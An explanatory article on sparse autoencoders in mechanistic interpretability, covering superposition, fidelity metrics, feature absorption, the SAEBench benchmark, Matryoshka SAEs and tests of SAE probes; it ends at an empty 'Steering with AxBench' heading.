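# Critiques of sparse autoencoder fidelity metrics, SAEBench and tests of practical usefulness

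## Fidelity metrics and the discovery of feature absorption, 2023 to 2024

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to break a language model's internal activity into parts a person can interpret. SAEs are a tool of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks. From 2023 onward they were among the field's most popular methods, and researchers proposed a series of improved designs, which nearly always meant designs that scored better on a few automatic measurements. Doubts about those measurements led to a broader benchmark, SAEBench, in 2025. That year Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized SAE research, and by 2026 other researchers were auditing SAEBench itself.

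### Superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. Many of these numbers, or neurons, respond to several unrelated concepts rather than just one.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues offered an explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). A model may represent each concept, or feature, as a direction in its activation space. An n-dimensional space has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. The model can therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition. Because the directions overlap slightly, reading off one feature also picks up a little of the other active features, which is called interference. When features are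 sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, few are active together and the interference stays small.

"Toy Models of Superposition" describes tiny networks trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it stored four, arranged as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. The paper acknowledges that nobody could yet tell how much of this carries over to real networks, but SAE researchers work on the assumption that much of it does.

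### What an SAE computes

If an activation is a sum of a few directions drawn from a long list, it may be possible to learn the list from many activations. In 2023 two groups tried this on language models with SAEs. The two founding papers were *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023). *Towards Monosemanticity* studied a one-layer model and, according to Anthropic's summary, decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

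An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z, most of whose entries are zero. The decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a latent. Its row in E determines when it fires, and its column in D is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. The word "feature" is better kept for a concept the model itself represents, because it is an open question whether a latent matches one.

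Training minimises a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the magnitudes of the latent activations, weighted by λ. Researchers want few latents to be active, but the number of active latents is not a smooth function that gradient-based training can minimize, so the penalty uses the sum instead. The columns of D are constrained to have length 1. Otherwise, an SAE could reduce the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every entry of z and scaling up D to compensate.

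The loss has no term for interpretability. Most of the designs that followed in 2024 changed how an SAE controls sparsity. TopK SAEs drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the k largest latents, JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, and Gated SAEs compute whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires.

### Three numbers for ranking SAEs

To compare designs, researchers used three quantities, known together as fidelity metrics. The first, variance explained, compares the reconstruction error with the natural spread of the activations around their mean x̄:

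variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The second is L0, the average number of non-zero entries of z per token. Lower means sparser.

Loss recovered asks instead what happens to the language model when the reconstruction takes the place of the real activation. It uses cross-entropy, which measures how little probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With H for the cross-entropy of the intact model, H₀ for its value when the activation is set to zero, and Hₛ for its value with the SAE's reconstruction in place,

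loss recovered = (H₀ − Hₛ) / (H₀ − H)

Suppose the intact model has a cross-entropy of 2.5, setting the activation to zero raises it to 12.5, and using the reconstruction gives 2.7. The score is 9.8 / 10 = 0.98, which looks nearly perfect. But cross-entropy has still risen by 0.2, which in natural-log units means that the geometric mean probability of the correct next token has fallen by about 18%. High scores are easy to get because the zero point of the scale is a badly damaged model. The choice of zero point is also a convention. Some researchers replace the activation with its mean instead of zero, and if that raised the cross-entropy only to 7.5, the same SAE would score 0.96. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that scores on the two scales are not comparable.

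Variance explained has a different weakness because activations can vary a lot along directions that have little effect on the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around one high-variance direction. Replacing that direction's values with values from other inputs barely changed the model's output after the first token. An SAE trained partly on the model's output had two latents for the same direction.

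### Why these numbers became the standard

Researchers used proxy metrics, measurable scores that stand in for what they actually want to measure, mostly out of necessity. Nobody has a list of the features inside a language model, so nobody can mark an SAE's latents right or wrong. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) give this reason in *SAEBench*. The proxies were reasonable. If activations really are sparse sums of features, the true decomposition will be both sparse and accurate, and an SAE that is neither has surely missed it.

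However, sparsity and accuracy do not show that a decomposition has found the model's features. Many sparse and accurate decompositions may have little to do with those features, and optimising for these two properties does not favour the right one. This is an instance of Goodhart's law: a measure used as a target tends to stop being a good measure. Sparsity may correlate with interpretability when nobody optimises for it, but if the pressure towards sparsity is strong enough, training will reduce the number of active latents by whatever means work, including ones that make latents harder to understand.

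Karvonen and colleagues take this to its limit with a thought experiment about an SAE of infinite width with an L0 of 1. Such an SAE could give every activation the model produces its own latent, with that activation's direction in the decoder. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly, and no SAE that fires at all could be sparser, so it would get the best possible score on all three metrics. But it would be a useless lookup table, in which the activations for "dog" in two different sentences share no latent. They conclude that fidelity is necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE.

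No one trains infinitely wide SAEs, and a thought experiment cannot establish whether the gap matters at ordinary sizes. The Gated SAE gave an early hint that it does. According to Shi and colleagues, it needed about half the L0 of the older design for the same fidelity at many points in the models tested. Yet human raters who did not know which SAE they were judging found the latents of both about equally interpretable. The proxy had improved substantially with no visible gain in interpretability, which was the aim, but there was still no case where a better score made the latents worse.

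### First letters as an answer key

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) got around the missing ground truth by picking a concept that anyone can check, the letter a word begins with. They mainly studied Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, a large public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind had trained on it. They used SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The prompts contained solved examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and ended with a new word whose first letter the model had to give. Gemma-2-2B does this well, so the information must be somewhere in its activations.

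To find out where, they trained 26 linear probes, one for each letter. A linear probe is a simple classifier, here a logistic regression, that learns from labelled examples to read one property off an activation vector. Each probe also yields a direction in activation space that represents its letter. A probe shows that information can be read from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

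The study then looked for the latent that best matched each probe, and scored both as classifiers. Precision is the share of a classifier's positive answers that are correct, recall is the share of true cases that it catches, and the F1 score combines the two. In nearly every case, one or two latents were the obvious match for a letter, but none of the SAEs did as well as the probes. SAEs with low L0 tended to have precise latents that missed many words, while those with high L0 tended to have latents that caught most words but also fired on many wrong ones.

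Part of the shortfall comes from feature splitting, a benign effect that Bricken and colleagues described in 2023. One latent of a small SAE becomes several more specific latents in a larger one. In a layer-0 SAE of Gemma Scope, Chanin and colleagues found two latents for the letter L. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l", and latent 7657 fires on tokens that start with a capital "L". Either one alone looks like a poor detector of the letter, but together they detect it well.

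The paper detected such cases with k-sparse probing, which selects the k latents most relevant to a concept and trains a classifier on those alone. For L, going from one latent to two raised the F1 score by around 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. The paper counted any jump above 0.03 as a split.

A split of this kind may be harmless, since both halves are easy to find and name, and the finer division is more useful for some purposes. Other splits lose the general category. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into commas, periods and question marks, leaving no latent for punctuation in general, which may be the category the model actually uses. Splitting also does not prove that the finer features exist in the model. Shi and colleagues review a construction in which the data contain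 exactly two features, yet a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieves a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two.

### The case of "short"

Splitting could not explain everything. In an SAE on layer 3 with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 looked like a clean detector of words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. In a sample prompt, it fired on several S-words but not on "short", even though the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it. Latent 1085 fired instead. It responds to variants of the word "short", and anyone browsing the SAE would label it that way.

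The decoder direction of latent 1085 pointed slightly along the probe's "starts with S" direction. The cosine similarity was 0.12 (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular), about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But on "short", latent 1085 fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 normally does, so it contributed roughly the same amount along the "starts with S" direction.

Two ablation tests checked whether the model relied on that contribution. An ablation sets a latent to zero and records what changes downstream, in this case the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the wrong ones. The SAE's reconstruction error was added back in so that the SAE's inaccuracy could not affect the result. Ablating latent 1085 on "short" lowered the measure by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. The drop could have occurred only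 because the model needs to know which word it is spelling, so the second test removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085's direction and ablated what remained. The effect disappeared, showing that the model relied on the S-information in latent 1085, even though that latent seemed to be about something else.

"A is for Absorption" used the term feature absorption for cases where a general latent fails to fire on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific latent has taken over its direction. This is a more serious problem than the split of L into upper and lower case, because the exceptions are hard to notice. A person who inspects latent 6510 sees many S-words and concludes that it tracks words starting with S, with no sign that it misses some. If the concept were deception rather than spelling, a monitor built on such a latent would miss cases that no one had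 thought to check.

### Why the loss rewards it

The loss causes feature absorption, as a small calculation shows. Let s be the direction for "starts with S" and t the direction for "short", both of length 1 and perpendicular. The word "short" starts with S, so its activation is s + t. The activation on other S-words is s, ignoring whatever else is active.

The interpretable dictionary has one latent for each direction. The alternative keeps the latent for s but gives the other latent the merged direction (s + t)/√2, which has length 1. To reconstruct s + t, the merged latent fires at strength √2 and the latent for s must stay off.

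| Dictionary | Decoder directions | Activations on "short" | L0 | L1 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | s and t | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 | s + t, exact |
| Merged latent | s and (s + t)/√2 | 0 and √2 | 1 | 1.41 | s + t, exact |

An ordinary encoder can produce this pattern. If the encoder row for the first latent is s − t, that latent's input is 1 − 1 = 0 on "short" and 1 on every other S-word. If the row for the second latent is √2·t, that latent fires at √2 on "short" and at zero elsewhere. The two dictionaries behave identically on the remaining S-words.

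Both dictionaries have the same variance explained and loss recovered, because the model receives the same vector from either one. The merged dictionary has a lower L0, so a ranking by fidelity puts it first even though it is the worse dictionary. The Goodhart argument therefore applies even in an ordinary case with two features and two latents.

Chanin and colleagues prove a related result in their Appendix A.2. They describe a family of dictionaries in which a parameter δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The encoder rows are s − δt and t, and the decoder columns are s and t + δs. Reconstruction is exact for every δ, while the L1 cost on "short" is 2 − δ, which falls from 2 to 1. The gain is larger than in the table because the proof doesn't rescale the absorbing column to length 1, as standard SAEs do, and the column's length grows to √2 at full absorption. With rescaling,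 the cost is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as δ grows. Absorption therefore still lowers the cost, but by about 29% instead of half.

Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares dictionaries only within a single family, so it does not establish that the best possible dictionary would absorb features. They also note that the two directions in the example are perpendicular, so absorption can arise without superposition, from just a hierarchy of features and a reward for sparsity.

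To test whether training actually ends up there, the authors trained an SAE with four latents on a toy model with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The authors then made feature 1 fire only when feature 0 did, and kept everything else the same, including feature 1's overall rate of 5%. The latent for feature 0 now stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction of the latent for feature 1 became a mixture of the two features' directions. The other two features, which still fired independently, were unaffected.

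Relaxing the set-up weakened absorption but did not remove it. When the strength of feature 0 varied a little, its latent still fired alongside feature 1, but at 0.22 instead of 1, and switched off once feature 0 was somewhat weaker than usual. This is called partial absorption. It also appeared when feature 1 occurred without its parent 5% of the time. A relative of the TopK SAE, trained on a slightly larger toy model, showed absorption just as clearly with no L1 penalty in its loss. Under a fixed limit on active latents, a latent saved on one feature can be used to reconstruct another, so training still rewards absorption.

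### Measuring absorption

Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate to measure how common this was in real SAEs. For each letter, they use k-sparse probing to find the main latents, including any split ones, so that harmless splits do not count as absorption. They then collect the tokens where the linear probe classifies the letter correctly but none of the main latents activate, sampling 200 at random if there are more. On each of these tokens, they estimate the ablation effect of every active latent. A token counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the second-largest effect. The rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly.

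The thresholds came from looking at the data. The paper reports that any value from 0.01 to 0.05 for the split threshold, above 0 and below 0.05 for the cosine, and from 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead in effect would work about as well. Shi and colleagues are less comfortable with three hand-set thresholds and note that nobody has estimated how often the metric gives false positives.

Absorption increased with both width and sparsity, with average rates of up to about 0.35, but showed no clear pattern by layer. This is a problem for the fidelity metrics because both changes tend to count as improvements. Extra width is the usual way to improve reconstruction, and the developers of most new designs advertised a lower L0 at the same fidelity. The September 2024 version of the paper, by Chanin and colleagues, covered only Gemma Scope. The later version, which they presented as a talk at NeurIPS in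 December 2025, adds SAEs they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, some with an L1 penalty and some with TopK. They found absorption in every one of the several hundred SAEs they tested.

The authors think the metric undercounts absorption. It requires that the main latents not activate at all, so it misses partial absorption, and it requires a single dominant absorbing latent, so it misses cases where several latents absorb the feature together. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, where it makes its prediction, so ablating anything at the word's position has almost no effect. They expect that absorption continues in the later layers, but the test cannot detect it there. SAEBench later replaced the ablation step with a measurement that works at any depth.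 *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) still applies the cosine floor of 0.025.

A more basic objection is that the test covers only one spelling task and treats the probe's direction as ground truth. If the model has no general "starts with S" feature that is active on "short", then latent 6510 should not activate there. The second ablation test partly addresses this objection, since removing the probe's direction from latent 1085 removed the effect on spelling. But that is detailed evidence about only one latent in one SAE. The claim that absorption is widespread depends on the measured absorption rate and on the argument that the SAE's training loss naturally leads to absorption.

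Absorption also made the latents less reliable for changing a model's behavior. In a further experiment, the researchers tried to make Gemma-2-2B name the wrong first letter of a word by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. With the best SAEs this worked well on average, but the edit succeeded completely on some words and had no effect on others. Their results suggested that varying an SAE's width or sparsity is not enough to fix absorption. Of several possible remedies, they thought the most promising was meta-SAEs, which are SAEs trained on the decoder directions of another SAE and can break a latent for "Einstein" into parts such as "German" and "physicist". Matryoshka SAEs, which require the first latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, were a later attempt to fix the problem. In 2026, *C²R*, by Jin, Wang and colleagues, still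 described absorption as widespread in large SAEs.

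## SAEBench and its findings, 2025

None of the three fidelity metrics detects absorption, so researchers needed other tests to compare SAE designs. Karvonen and colleagues put eight metrics into one software package, SAEBench. A beta version came out on 10 December 2024, and the paper followed in March 2025.

In the beta, the original ReLU design showed less absorption than the newer TopK and JumpReLU designs. For the March release, the researchers improved their training recipe for ReLU SAEs, which then showed the most absorption of all. They suspect that the earlier ReLU SAEs showed less absorption because they had many dead latents, which never fire. An apparent difference between two designs may therefore come from how well each was trained.

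Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on the same text in the same order to make the comparison fair. The SAEs covered seven designs: ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, BatchTopK, P-anneal and Matryoshka. BatchTopK limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others. P-anneal gradually changes the shape of the sparsity penalty during training. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, with target L0s from 20 to 640. Half were trained on activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and half on activations from layer 8 of the much smaller Pythia-160M. Running every test on one SAE takes a little under two hours on a consumer graphics card.

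### Reconstruction, probing and absorption

SAEBench keeps loss recovered, one of the older metrics. It also includes a k-sparse probing test, which measures whether a few latents are enough to recognize a concept that people have already labelled. The test has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography, the language of a speech in the European Parliament or the programming language of a file. For each task, it averages every latent's activation over a text, picks the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, and measures how accurately a classifier trained on them labels new texts. Karvonen and colleagues mainly report k = 1, where a high score means a single latent tracks the concept well.

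The absorption test uses the same first-letter task as the original study, but measures how much each latent contributes along the probe's direction. For example, if the main "starts with S" latents contribute 2 units on the word "short" and other latents contribute 3, the absorption score for that word is 3 / (2 + 3) = 0.6. SAEBench averages the score over all words the probe classifies correctly and reports one minus the average, so that higher is better.

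This version detects the partial and shared absorption that the original metric missed. It also drops the minimum cosine similarity requirement, so any active latent with a positive contribution counts as absorbing. As a result, the score may include small, accidental overlaps with unrelated latents.

### Automated interpretability

Interpreting 65,000 latents by hand is impractical, so SAEBench uses a language model, GPT-4o mini, to interpret a random sample of 1,000 latents that are not dead. The procedure follows *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024).

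1. The software collects passages on which the latent fires. Some are those with the strongest activations, and it draws others at random, favoring stronger activations.
2. It marks the tokens on which the latent fired, and the language model writes a short description of what they have in common.
3. The software assembles 14 new passages: two with very strong activations, two more drawn in favor of stronger activations, and ten random ones.
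4. A judge, which is again GPT-4o mini, sees the description and the shuffled passages, and predicts which of them activate the latent.
5. The latent's score is the share of correct predictions, and the SAE's score is the average over the sampled latents.

A high score means that the descriptions predict well when latents fire. However, even a judge that always answers "no" can score 0.71. If a latent fires on none of the ten random passages, which is likely for a rare latent, that judge is right 10 times out of 14.

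Older methods asked the judge to estimate how strongly a latent fires on each token. Paulo and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no answer captures most of what matters, since a sparse latent is inactive nearly all the time, and that it takes much less compute. They also note that scoring a latent by when it fires can miss an effect on the output that is easy to describe. One latent in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the texts that trigger it have no simple pattern in common, and it scored only 0.6.

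### Latents that fire too often

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued in 2025 that taking a plain average in the final step can hide latents that fire very often and mean very little. They imagine an SAE in which a small group of latents copies the whole activation vector, while each of the others detects one specific pair of words.

With the dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, about 2,300 of 65,000 latents would do the copying. If these scored 0 for interpretability and every word-pair latent scored 1, the plain average would be about 0.96. Yet on a typical token, one word-pair latent would fire alongside some 2,300 meaningless ones, so anyone who looked at the active latents would learn almost nothing.

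L0 does not rule out such latents, because it depends only on how often latents fire on average. If latent i fires on a fraction fᵢ of tokens, then

L0 = f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M = M × (mean firing rate)

where M is the number of latents. Take an SAE with 10,000 latents and an L0 of 50. Every latent could fire on 0.5% of tokens. Or 50 latents could fire on half of all tokens, with the remaining 9,950 firing on about 0.25% each. A penalty on L0 treats the two cases alike, so training will produce high-frequency latents whenever they help reconstruction. The same holds for TopK SAEs, where k fixes L0 directly.

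Smith and colleagues recommend that researchers also report an average that weights each latent's score sᵢ by its firing rate:

weighted score = (Σ fᵢsᵢ) / (Σ fᵢ)

In the imagined SAE, this falls below 0.001. SAEBench records the share of high-frequency latents, but its interpretability score is an unweighted average.

The DeepMind team also tried to remove these high-frequency latents during training by adding a penalty that grows with the square of each latent's firing rate. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents, this eliminated most of them and made reconstruction slightly worse. The unweighted average of interpretability scores showed no clear pattern, while the weighted average tended to be better with the new penalty than with the standard JumpReLU design. The team was still unsure that it had improved anything, because the penalty might just split one meaningless latent into several that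 fire less often, and some high-frequency latents might be meaningful.

There is good evidence for that last possibility. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had already described a latent in GPT-2 small that was active on about 40% of tokens and fired more strongly as a text went on. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025), Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether such latents come from the model or from SAE training. They removed all the directions that high-frequency latents used from Gemma-2-2B's activations, then trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned very few high-frequency latents, whereas removing the directions of an equal number of rarer latents did not have this effect.

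Some of the latents tracked position in the text, the first letter of the next word, or how uncertain the model was about its next token. Sun and colleagues explained less than half of the latents, so many may still be noise. But a penalty based only on firing rate cannot distinguish the meaningful latents from the rest.

### Interventions

The other four metrics measure the effect of changing some latents. A good SAE should make it possible to change one thing without disturbing others.

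*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of facts about entities such as cities. The test takes latent values from the word "Tokyo" and inserts them where the model processes "Paris". If the chosen latents represent only the continent, the model should place Paris in Asia but still complete "People in Paris speak" with "French". The Cause score is the share of cases in which the targeted fact changes as intended, and the Isolation score is the share in which other facts stay the same. The final score is the average of the two, so an intervention that changes nothing scores about 0.5. SAEBench trains a mask to choose which latents to transfer, and tests facts about cities and Nobel laureates.

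The unlearning test measures how well a sparse autoencoder can be used to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. The researchers find latents that fire often on biology texts but rarely on Wikipedia articles, and set them to negative values whenever they activate. They then test the model on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and about unrelated subjects such as geography. They try several settings, discard any that push accuracy on the unrelated questions below 99%, and keep the one that most reduces accuracy on the biology questions. A high score means the model lost much of the targeted knowledge and little else.

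*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP). Both set selected latents to zero. This is a demanding test because it removes a concept only if those latents contain all of it, whereas setting a few latents to large values can change a model's behavior even if the concept is spread over many.

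SCR starts with a deliberately biased classifier. The researchers train it to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learns to rely on gender as well as profession. A second probe, trained to recognize gender, identifies the latents that matter most for gender. The test sets those latents to zero and measures the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set, with men and women in both professions:

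SCR = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_ceiling − A_base)

A_base is the accuracy before the ablation, A_ablated is the accuracy after it, and A_ceiling is the accuracy of a probe trained for profession on unbiased data. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75 and the ceiling is 0.95, the score is 0.15 / 0.35 = 0.43, meaning the ablation recovered 43% of the accuracy lost to the bias. If the "gender" latents also carry information about profession, zeroing them removes that information too and lowers the score.

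TPP extends the idea to datasets without a built-in bias. It trains one probe per class, for instance for accountants, architects, attorneys, dentists and filmmakers. It then zeroes the latents most relevant to one class and compares the effects:

TPP = (average accuracy drop for the targeted class) − (average drop for the other classes)

If removing the attorney latents lowers the attorney probe's accuracy by 0.25 and the other probes' accuracy by 0.03 on average, the attorney class contributes 0.22. For both metrics, the main results use 20 ablated latents, few enough for a person to inspect.

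### Matryoshka SAEs

The design that did best on these tests was an attempt to fix absorption by changing the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, named it after Russian nesting dolls. A Matryoshka SAE has to reconstruct the activation several times, each time with a larger share of its latents:

loss = ‖x − x̂₍₂₀₄₈₎‖² + ‖x − x̂₍₆₁₄₄₎‖² + ‖x − x̂₍₁₄₃₃₆₎‖² + ‖x − x̂₍₃₀₇₂₀₎‖² + ‖x − x̂₍₆₅₅₃₆₎‖²

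x̂₍₂₀₄₈₎ is the reconstruction from the first 2,048 latents alone, and the last term uses all 65,536. The full loss has a small additional term. BatchTopK controls sparsity. With only 2,048 latents, the first group reconstructs the input best by learning general concepts, and later latents can add detail.

The earlier example of "short" shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the latent for "starts with S" is in the first group and the latent for "short" is in the last. The activation on "short" is s + t. If the S latent fires, the first reconstruction is s and its squared error is 1. If it doesn't fire and the later latent encodes the S-information instead, the first reconstruction is zero and the error is 2. Absorption still uses one fewer active latent, but it now makes each of the four smaller reconstructions worse. When both latents are in the same group, the loss doesn't discourage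 absorption in this way.

Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 40.

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |
| Absorption rate (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |

A ranking by variance explained would put BatchTopK first. The extra reconstructions made training take about 50% longer.

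### What SAEBench found

Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: absorption, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and sparse probing. This result applies to the largest SAEs on Gemma-2-2B at L0s between about 40 and 200, and the advantage often disappeared above 200. The project's web page describes them only as "near best" on sparse probing. On loss recovered at low L0, BatchTopK came first and Matryoshka fifth of the seven designs.

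The ranking of the other designs also varied by metric. Gated SAEs, for example, scored better than P-anneal SAEs on loss recovered but worse on absorption. Several designs developed mainly to improve reconstruction were hard to tell apart on the new tests.

The evidence for Matryoshka SAEs is stronger on some metrics than on others. Their lead on absorption is large, and their loss function provides a clear reason for it. The SCR and TPP results are weaker evidence because Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that these metrics fail several tests of reliability. The Matryoshka paper and SAEBench share two authors and use the same tests, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

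Tests on artificial data, where the true features are known, provide some further support. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found that Matryoshka SAEs recovered those features best despite poor reconstruction. However, about two-thirds of the features in that dataset belong to hierarchies, the kind of structure the Matryoshka design is meant to handle.

Making SAEs wider had mixed effects. From 4,000 to 65,000 latents, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for all of them, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. SCR fell for most designs but generally improved for Matryoshka. Part of the fall could be an artifact of ablating only 20 latents, which are a smaller share of a larger SAE. Karvonen and colleagues checked this by ablating between 5 and 500 latents and found that most designs still got worse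 with width. They suspect that splitting and absorption are the cause. The Gemma Scope SAEs, which go up to a million latents, showed the same trade-off between reconstruction and absorption.

No single L0 was best on every metric. Low values often helped automated interpretability, while high values helped loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL and TPP. SCR and sparse probing often peaked in between. The paper suggests an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. TPP surprisingly favored values above 400, while the closely related SCR did not. The researchers guess that very sparse SAEs pack several concepts into one latent, but this does not explain why only one of the two metrics would suffer.

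The SAE designs scored within a narrow range on sparse probing. Every SAE clearly beat the 0.65 accuracy of a baseline that used single entries of the activation vector. SAEBench later added a version of this test with 113 datasets.

### Limits the researchers acknowledged

Most of the new metrics need labelled concepts, and good labels exist for only a few concepts. The tests cover letters, professions, product types, languages and some facts about cities and people, so they involve a small fraction of each SAE's latents. The unlearning score depends on a single set of biology questions because Gemma-2-2B did too poorly on the other available test sets.

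The results also depend on the model. On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs had no advantage on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues think that such a small model represents concepts like profession too weakly for the test to work. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly. It also leaves open how far the findings from Gemma-2-2B apply to much larger models.

SAEBench reports its eight metrics separately rather than combining them into a single score, because they have different scales and different amounts of noise, and any set of weights would be arbitrary. Someone who wants to remove a bias from a classifier also needs a different SAE from someone who wants accurate reconstruction.

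On several tasks, methods that do not use SAEs did better than any SAE. For RAVEL, the researchers trained a supervised method as an upper reference point, and it scored 0.87. They kept such tasks to cover a wider range of abilities, so a high rank on SAEBench does not mean that an SAE is the best tool for a given task.

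## Tests on practical tasks and DeepMind's decision, 2025

In early 2025 several groups tested directly whether SAEs are worth using. If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should outperform simpler methods on some task that people can describe without mentioning interpretability. Such a task has its own right answers, so researchers can score it without a list of the model's true features. Smith and colleagues would have been encouraged even if SAEs had only come close to a strong baseline, provided they worked in a clearly different way.

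### Probes on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on probing. An SAE computes its latents from the activation, so they cannot contain information that the activation lacks. Any advantage must come from how the latents represent that information. A classifier trained on a few latents, each standing for one concept, has fewer ways to fit chance patterns in the training data than one trained on thousands of raw activation values. This should matter most when the data are scarce or faulty.

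The researchers collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on the front page, a tweet is happy or a named athlete plays basketball. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. Their SAE probes used k-sparse probing with 16 or 128 latents. The baselines were logistic regression on the raw activation and four other standard classifiers.

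They scored each probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Anyone who trains many SAE probes and reports the one with the best test score will make SAEs look better than they are. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows". For each task, they chose the method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with the SAE probes added. The difference measures what SAEs add for someone who already has the baselines.

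With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the procedure chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- They cut the training set, to as few as two examples.
- They varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%.
- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They tested the probes on text of a different kind from the training data, for instance in another language.

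With scarce or unbalanced data, adding SAE probes brought no meaningful improvement at any setting, although the procedure selected them for up to 40 datasets. In the other two conditions, the validation data did not resemble the test data, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression. Logistic regression did better on average in both conditions.

In one failure on unfamiliar text, a latent that seemed to detect mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Dropping latents that looked irrelevant to the task recovered only a small part of the performance that SAE probes lost on unfamiliar data.

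In 2024, a team at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. That team took each latent's maximum over the whole text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the maximum on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes beat the baselines rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the SAE probes now used the whole text, while the baselines still used only one token. Once the researchers added a baseline that learns which tokens to weigh most heavily, the share fell to 8.7%. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared when they worked hard on the baseline.

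They also used the SAEs from SAEBench to compare eight designs released between 2023 and 2024. Reconstruction at a given sparsity had improved over those two years, but newer designs did only very slightly better at probing, and the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that reconstruction loss may be a poor proxy for the uses people care about. They acknowledged that probing is also a proxy, and that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

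### Steering with AxBench

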